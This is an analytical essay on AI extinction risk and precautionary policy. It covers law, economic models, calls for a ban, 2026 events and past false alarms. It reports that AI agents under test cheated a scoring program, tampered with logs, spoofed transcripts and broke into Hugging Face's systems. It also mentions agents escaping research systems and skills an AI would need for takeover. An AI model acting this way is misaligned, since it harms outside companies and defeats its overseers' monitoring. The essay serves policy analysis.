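The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts on thin evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, people may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

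The dilemma is worse when a technology changes faster than the law. Suppose companies release a new generation of models every six months and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. A law that responds to evidence about one generation will then take effect four generations later.

The experts describe two ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance how it will respond if tests reveal a particular danger, so that no time is lost arguing afterwards. Or a government can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer can release the model under the first approach but not under the second. The first approach also depends on tests revealing the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will.

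On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of the leaders of the resulting group was Fei-Fei Li, who had also signed the article by Bommasani and his colleagues. The group's report on frontier AI policy came out in June 2025 and drew on several historical cases:

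- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies had their own research on the harm that smoking does, and they publicly cast doubt on it.
- **Energy.** Oil companies' scientists projected global warming quite accurately while the companies emphasised uncertainty.
- **The internet.** Early designers built a network for a small group of people who trusted one another, and security was hard to add later.

The tobacco and energy cases support laws like SB 53, because the evidence existed but the public couldn't see it. The internet is a better argument for early precaution, because early decisions became hard to reverse even though nobody was hiding anything. But the danger was real in all three cases, so they can't show how often early action would have been a waste.

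The group also observed that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. That is true, and it is a reply to anyone who wants casualties as proof. But this prediction is possible because physicists have a very good theory of nuclear weapons, and nobody has such a theory of superintelligence.

### Does international law already require precaution?

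Druzin and colleagues argue that the law requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law because it has spread from environmental treaties to public health and trade. The principle applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and they think the alarm among AI experts is enough to establish such a threat. Human rights law also requires states to protect people's lives against foreseeable dangers, even ones that may never materialise.

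Druzin and colleagues would like governments to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm, but they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. Their own footnotes contain some of the best evidence against their position. The World Trade Organization panel that ruled on Europe's GM crops in 2006 noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend towards" making it customary law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

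The human rights part of the argument has similar difficulties. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person. Druzin and colleagues answer that the court has been less strict about dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip near people's homes. But the rubbish tip case, from Turkey, concerned a methane explosion that had already killed 39 people, and the danger of methane at such sites was well known. They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, and a government could make the same argument about superintelligence.

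Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. Human rights law binds states, not companies, and it lets states choose how to protect people. A government could argue that a disclosure law or a safety institute was enough, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take. The duty would also be hard to enforce. China has signed but not ratified the main United Nations treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States ratified it on the condition that people can't rely on it directly in American courts.

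The argument gives much stronger support to the claim that governments *may* restrict AI. Under a World Trade Organization ruling on asbestos, a country may in good faith base a health measure on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. If a government restricted imports of AI products because it believed Hinton and Bengio, it would have a respectable defence.

### Resilience instead of restriction

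In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a paper on ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI. Druzin and colleagues quote Castro and McLaughlin's warning that precaution would "limit innovation and discourage adoption", and their complaint that it comes from exaggerated fears or from overlooking laws that already deal with the problem. As with Golden Rice, delay can harm people whom nobody counts. But this argument, like Max More's case for innovation, is much stronger for products whose faults people can fix than for technology that could cause a disaster nobody would survive.

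Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare two approaches, the first of which is to restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, much as governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think this would be very hard to enforce and would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that a single failure could affect everybody. If the restriction failed, people would have no other protection. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the second approach, resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

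Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails. A government could try to stop AI models from writing persuasive emails, but a model can't identify fraud without information about who is sending the email and why. Email providers and banks are better placed to stop the fraud because they can look for suspicious links and payments. Their defences work even if the criminals used a stolen model or no AI.

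Casper and colleagues also list many resilience measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which SB 53 requires. The disagreement is about restrictions. Resilience depends on surviving the damage, so it is a poor answer to human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't find this troubling because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give people time to adapt. But that is itself a forecast, and they criticise others for basing policy on speculative forecasts. If theirs is wrong, a society that relied on resilience might not survive. They can fairly reply that heavy restrictions would make society more fragile if fears of superintelligence are wrong.

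### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI down could also mean giving up faster growth and better medicine. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a simple economic model to examine how much extinction risk is worth accepting for growth.

Suppose that using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a chance δ of killing everybody each year. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI brings a 10% gain in consumption and an expected loss of δ × *v*, so using AI is worthwhile as long as δ × *v* is below 10%. At today's *v*, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7% a year.

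If δ is 1%, the expected loss starts at 6%, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, *v* rises, because life becomes more enjoyable and extra money matters less. They should stop using it when *v* reaches 10. How long this takes depends on η, the measure of risk aversion from Weitzman's formula. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- If η = 1, *v* is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, which makes people about 55 times richer. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
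- If η = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. This takes about four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%.

If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12% in the first year, and people should stop at once in both cases. Jones says that his figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". Doubling a made-up number can change the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none, so a government can't rely on the model to decide what to do. The model is more useful for explaining why sensible people disagree. It also shows that enormous wealth may not be worth much risk. With η = 2, even infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

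The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the premise that people can value extra years of life much more than extra money. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. Everyone alive will die without better medicine, and superintelligence might provide it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

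This result is less absurd than it sounds because it doesn't require much confidence in the benefits. Suppose superintelligence has only a 1% chance of extending life this much, and survivors otherwise live another 40 years. Their remaining life expectancy after a safe launch would be about 54 years, and the acceptable risk would still be 25%.

Bostrom also considers a third option, which is to delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. If they reduce the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in his model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, another year of research would lower it by only about two percentage points, which doesn't make up for the people who would die during that year. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% should therefore wait about eight months, and someone who puts it at 50% should wait more than nine years.

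These results count only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a much greater loss. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a decision about the best date would have to consider important factors he left out. He also calls it "plausible" in that version that launching fairly soon would increase our life expectancy, whereas he called it "clear" in the original.

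The comparison with surgery is also flawed because a heart patient risks only her own life. The average of 40 years includes people with very different interests. By the same formula, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch when the risk is about 48%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait until it falls to about 13%. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and might gain from an early launch, calls the acceleration that Bostrom mostly favours "abhorrent".

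Spending on safety is easier to justify than either a launch or a long delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of output annually if the spending worked. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even when giving no weight to future generations.

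### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The signatories want the ban to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

The statement's conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and that burden is much heavier than the one in SB 1047. A company could have complied with SB 1047 by taking reasonable care, but it could not meet these conditions by itself, because it would also have to persuade most scientists and the public. The condition about public support fits Adrian Kent's view that people with no stake in an experiment should help decide what risk is acceptable.

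The condition about scientific consensus may be impossible to meet. AI Impacts' surveys found that researchers disagree widely about the risk, and the signatories don't say how much agreement would be enough. It may also be impossible to learn how a superintelligence behaves without building one. Read and Burnham created the same problem for GM crops when they asked for tests that nobody could safely carry out.

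Supporters of a ban can answer that scientists sometimes establish safety in advance. Giddings and Mangano used the survival of old stars to show that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the Earth. No one has found a similar argument for superintelligence, but the ban would let researchers study weaker systems in the meantime and let people use them in medicine. It would therefore sacrifice far fewer benefits than stopping all work on AI.

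If safety research never succeeded, the ban would be permanent. That isn't necessarily a reason to reject it, even on Bostrom's assumptions. In his model, it is best never to launch if future years are discounted at a standard rate of 3% a year, the risk is 50%, and research doesn't reduce it.

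## The extinction warnings and company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Until then, people who warned about AI had relied mostly on theory, small experiments and surveys of experts. Now they could point to a large, well-documented case of AI systems doing something serious that nobody had asked them to do. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice stopped training some of its models, and extinction had become front-page news.

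### What the agents did

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In a later account, OpenAI said that the models were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and that a research model used only internally caused most of the trouble. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

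OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared an unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, and they spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined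 the attack.

Early reports suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) described them searching Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. In either case, they were trying to get a good result on a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

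The incident is strong evidence that current AI agents can take unauthorised action on a large scale and try to conceal some of it. The agents ran on only a few models, so their decisions to join were probably closer to one bad tendency repeated 700 times than to hundreds of independent choices. That makes the incident easier to explain, but it also means that a fault in one model can appear at once everywhere the model is used.

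The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents showed no sign of aiming to destroy humanity, nothing they did came close to showing that they could, and a fairly small company, Hugging Face, caught them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

The lack of malice is less reassuring than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would die because they are in the way of some other goal, and the agents did harm a company in pursuit of a test score. The investigators also can't say how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse. This may be difficult because what an agent appears to have written isn't always a reliable guide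 to what it was doing. The investigators found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they examined.

Barnett and colleagues, who think engineers will learn to control AI from its early failures, could say that this is the kind of failure they had in mind, since it was alarming and people survived it. But people have to notice such failures to learn from them, and OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It does seem to have been a major warning, but it looks doubtful that it was the last, since more cases soon came to light. Shapshak's *AI safety warnings finally heard* (2026) recounts that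 by late September, Anthropic had said that its models hacked four companies and Google had said that its agents hacked three.

### The warnings of September and October

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and explained why on X. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so felt obliged to reach superintelligence first (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

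His most quoted sentence was that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about what his colleagues believe, and "could" is compatible with any probability above zero. Evan Hubinger confirmed the belief the next day and gave his own estimate of more than 10%, but for the next decade, which runs to 2036 rather than 2030. He also described the risk from today's models as "low", according to Dnews' *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να «εξοντώσει την ανθρωπότητα»*. He worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself, so his estimate includes a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

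Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, lent his support by saying this was not an unreasonable estimate. But he offered no new evidence, and when he gave his own figure of 10–20%, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, went further than Hubinger on timing. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

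The highest of these estimates came from Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he was "not claiming precision". He argued that the basic disagreements about AI won't be settled until it is too late to change course, so people have to act before then, and that development should pause now.

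Irving has been unusually open about how he arrived at 50%. He used to say that the risk was somewhere between 10% and 90% and that he couldn't narrow it down. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. That is reasonable if every number in the range seems about equally plausible to him. But the answer depends on the range he starts with. Someone who thought the risk was between 0.1% and 10% could take the middle just as honestly and get about 5%.

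The midpoint of Irving's range hardly matters for the decision he cares about. In the earlier example of a government choosing whether to pause, pausing was better whenever the danger was above 3.7%, and his whole range is above that. His critics would do better to question its lower bound of 10%.

Irving also told Glavred's source that he doesn't expect his estimate to leave that range before it is clear whether humanity survives. This somewhat weakens the usual argument for the pause he wants, which is that waiting will let people learn whether the danger is real. A pause could still be very valuable to him if it cut the risk from 50% to 20%, but he shouldn't expect it to reassure everyone.

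### What the critics said

Big Technology, an industry newsletter, called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and complained that adding a percentage makes a guess look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo's writer agreed, as did Michael Vermeer of RAND, who called such forecasts prophecies. Hinton and Irving have both conceded the point about their own numbers. The complaint is fair when a headline treats 10% as a finding, and it is a good reason to distrust Roman Yampolskiy's latest figure, which Axios gives as 99.99%. But Big Technology's writer also thought it would be "unwise to discount these fears completely". Anyone who believes that has already accepted most of what a case for precaution needs, because nobody can show that an unquantifiable risk is small.

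Talking Points Memo also complained that thinking about extinction distracts people from disasters that are easier to imagine, such as an AI system taking over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone out. Such disasters are a sensible place to start. Defences against them would probably help against worse ones too, although a plan for restoring power only works if people survive to carry it out.

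Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objects that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields the disaster would come from, according to Talking Points Memo. Irving's essay offers a partial answer. He thinks an AI would need four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he considers these very close to what companies already train their models to do. AI researchers are qualified to judge most of these skills, and the Hugging Face agents showed early forms of at least two. But the list covers how an AI might get power better than how it would then kill eight billion people. People who study pathogens, food supplies and heavy industry would need to assess that part, so Marcus's objection still stands.

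Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disturbing.

Journalists were more annoyed by how little Coxon revealed. Forlini pointed out that he named no project that should stop and produced no documents. Another reporter she quotes said he wasn't blowing the whistle on anything, only expressing broad ideas. That is accurate, so his post adds almost nothing to the evidence about AI itself. But it is evidence that he was sincere, because he gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was expected to sell stock to the public.

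Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, objects to who gets to set the terms of the debate. He was dismayed that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and he thinks the industry has spent years encouraging the idea that its creations are too brilliant for outsiders to understand. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complains that interviewers treat both enthusiastic and terrified insiders with awe, while critics end up in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe of University College London fears that regulation based on a "future fantasy" will leave the companies' existing power untouched.

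One version of this objection is that the warnings are advertising. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Coxon denied this in his post, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Big Technology gives a better reason to believe him. The warnings led politicians to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when both companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Shapshak reports that OpenAI put off its share sale during that month's panic. A call for *everyone* to slow down would hurt the leading companies less, since it leaves them in the lead, and President Trump's allies have called such appeals self-serving. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why people like Hinton and Irving, who have left the companies, say much the same.

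Ball could accept all this and still be right about the framing. Reporters pay more attention to a frightened engineer than to a linguist, and a few companies shouldn't get to define a danger to everybody. Adrian Kent made a similar point about physicists and colliders. These are reasons to bring in more people, but they have no bearing on whether the engineers are wrong.

Some people become more worried when they look into the risk. Gowers used to think climate change was the thing to worry about, and he avoided reading about AI extinction partly because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He now thinks his old objections were "layer-1 arguments", the first ones that come to mind, which people on the other side answered long ago. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. His case shows that someone can take the risk seriously without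 working in the industry or being confident about the future.

The last objection is that frightened governments make bad laws. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. In his view, there is no "one" AI, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, which already have their own rules. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and disagrees with Trump on most issues, had both just said something similar. Khan said there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

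Lind is probably right about a faulty medical tool. The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into his scheme, because the model was a research system that its maker was still testing, not a product in any industry. Hugging Face did report the attack to the police, so existing law wasn't useless, but a prosecution comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is extinction. The comparison with Covid also counts against waiting, because if people write bad laws in a panic, they should write AI laws before an emergency, when there is time to argue.

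### What the companies stopped

Between August and October, OpenAI and Anthropic took four steps that delayed their work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes OpenAI's September pause. Posts by the two companies and a Reuters report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release, cover the other three.

| Step | What came before it | What stopped, and for how long |
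|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned training run until August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests | Riskier kinds of training for several weeks, and cybersecurity tests by outsiders |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days |
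| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The public release planned for October, with no end date |

The pauses were sacrifices for companies in a race, but each came after something had already gone wrong, not in response to the mere possibility of extinction. They were also short. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and at that rate 11 days would lower a 20% risk to 19.94%.

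OpenAI learned something in those 11 days, as Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay requires. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI and its suppliers then repaired. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest assurance, since the agents in July had worked on their problem for days.

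Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the most precautionary of the four steps, because OpenAI acted on tests before the public could use the model. California's SB 1047 would have required something similar by law. OpenAI instead chose the standard and ran the tests itself, and it can reverse the decision.

A company that stops alone gives up its lead and removes only part of the danger, because its rivals carry on. So each may keep going even if all would prefer that everyone stop. That is why more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but left open when those tools should be used.

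Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he blamed commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access and then coordinate with each other, and that countries cooperate after that. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to Shapshak.

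Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They would make it harder for a company to miss warning signs as OpenAI did, but they have no power to stop anything. There was also some reason to wonder how open Anthropic would be, because CBS News had reported days earlier that the company hadn't shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with testing bodies outside the United States, including Irving's old institute.

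### The White House says no

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay appeared, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up his position as "all gas, no brakes". His main reason is competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). His refusal doesn't violate the weak precautionary principle, because he justifies it by the risk of losing ground to China and not by scientific uncertainty. But his argument assumes that China wouldn't slow down too, which is less certain than he makes it sound. He and President Xi have since discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

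At the end of September, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of six technology companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump uses this term in place of "artificial intelligence", which he has ordered the executive branch to stop using. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to check on both. Trump calls the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, and the companies did not promise to slow down.

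In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the force as a result of his meeting with the companies. Its members met the signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. Each company is to hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. This is faster than legislation usually moves, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and an auditor who finds a dangerous model can only report it.

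### November and December

The warnings continued, some of them from more senior people. In late November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, noted that Wang didn't suggest that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it, according to Common Dreams. Wang may be in the uncomfortable but common position of sincerely fearing an AI race while not wanting to be the first to leave it.

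Others gave deadlines for acting. Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year". In early December Yoshua Bengio thought there might be only about six months left to halt the riskiest work, and he joined Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, in calling for a stop to training the most advanced models. Tallinn's proposal would let people keep using existing models. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, disagreed, saying that appropriate rules could keep people in control, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Nobody has shown that the time left can be estimated to within a few months, so these deadlines are at least as uncertain as the percentages. They are also riskier for the people who give them, because if June passes without a disaster, many listeners will conclude that Bengio was wrong about the danger as well as the date.

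Political opinion has moved somewhat towards the people giving the warnings. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and bills in circulation would require independent testing of the most advanced models, incident reports, or a way to shut systems down, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. A new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a campaign for a halt, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write a good law.

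Lawmakers have not agreed on which of these ideas to adopt or whether a federal law should override state laws, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first voted on it.

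## How often past warnings were false alarms, and how AI compares

Famous disputes, such as those over climate change, particle colliders and GM crops, are a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong. Someone who favours caution can pick asbestos, tobacco and global warming, where people waited too long, while a critic can pick scares that came to nothing. A fairer test would collect cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

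Hansen and Tickner came fairly close to this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published as a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The project's first volume, from 2001, had covered only dangers that people ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable.

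### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of which came from a few authors.

They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had imposed some measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the suspected risk didn't exist. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, then on individual studies. They usually rejected the claim of a false alarm if the experts disagreed.

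| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive mistake they describe began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The cause was a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never came back, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

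Ford was wrong about the flu, but his decision may still have been reasonable. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, and he asked Congress for $135 million. On money alone, that was worth spending if there was more than about a 2% chance of a similar pandemic that the vaccine would prevent. A member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. This would have kept the choice open, as Arrow and Fisher recommend, but the official in charge apparently thought distributing it would then take too long.

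The other three false alarms did less damage. Saccharin got a warning label in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that doesn't seem to apply to people. American regulators held back food irradiation for years. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case that year's blight was as bad as the last, but it was milder.

### What the count can't show

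Of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed, only four (less than 5%) passed a strict test, and they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed ones. But they didn't take a sample of all warnings, so this percentage doesn't measure how often warnings are false. They also had no comparable list of missed alarms, only case studies that the project's editors had chosen.

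The result is embarrassing for the critics of regulation, who presumably chose examples of false alarms that they thought were good. These included global warming, the hole in the ozone layer, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

The share of false alarms depends mostly on how one counts the unresolved cases. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real or false, 4 were false, or about 12%. If all the unresolved cases also turned out to be false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Later evidence on some of the unresolved cases has pointed toward a false alarm. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer, and the US National Academies' 2016 review of GM organisms was mostly reassuring.

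Leaving out alarms that led to no regulation is harder to defend. In 1998 a paper about 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which large studies later failed to find. Governments kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner didn't count this alarm. But many British parents acted on it and refused the vaccine for their children.

The "real" cases also need careful interpretation, because a case counted as real if a hazard existed and someone was exposed to it, however exaggerated the original warning was. A 1996 American assessment found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitudes, but that most forests were not known to have been harmed. It was therefore wrong either to call acid rain harmless or to expect most forests to die.

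The European Environment Agency says the project illustrates how "damaging and costly" neglect of the precautionary principle can be, a starting point that favors precaution. The verdict on nuclear power shows some of this leaning. Critics say that American fear of reactors left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that utilities cancelled reactors largely because they were expensive, and that radioactive waste was also a problem. Cost explains many of the cancellations but doesn't show that the fear was justified. If the fear kept even a few coal plants open, their air pollution could easily have killed more people than the 1976 vaccine.

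Warnings that nobody acted on or criticized are also missing. Some must have been right and many were probably nonsense, but neither kind leaves much of a record.

### Famines that didn't come and computers that didn't fail

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did kill several million people that decade, but the world's food supply grew faster than its population.

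Ehrlich's warning is unlikely to have helped prevent the famine he predicted. He had said that no emergency programme could prevent it, and Indian farmers were already growing the new short-stemmed wheats when his book came out. He also supported a proposal to stop sending food aid to countries that seemed beyond help, including India. If governments had acted on his overconfident forecast and cut off that aid, they might have caused a famine.

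It is hard to say whether the precautions against the year 2000 computer problem worked. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. By the usual estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing them. Very little of importance failed on January 1, 2000, but that would have been true whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

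Italy and Russia had prepared much less for Y2K and also had few serious problems. This suggests that some of the money spent on preparation elsewhere was wasted, though these countries relied less on computers and could use software that American companies had already fixed. Tests run before the deadline are better evidence. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke, and some programs did fail, so the danger was real, though its size is uncertain.

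If governments paused AI development and no catastrophe followed, people would have the same argument. Supporters would credit the pause, and critics would say there had never been anything to fear. Nobody can set a clock forward to see what a superintelligence would do.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

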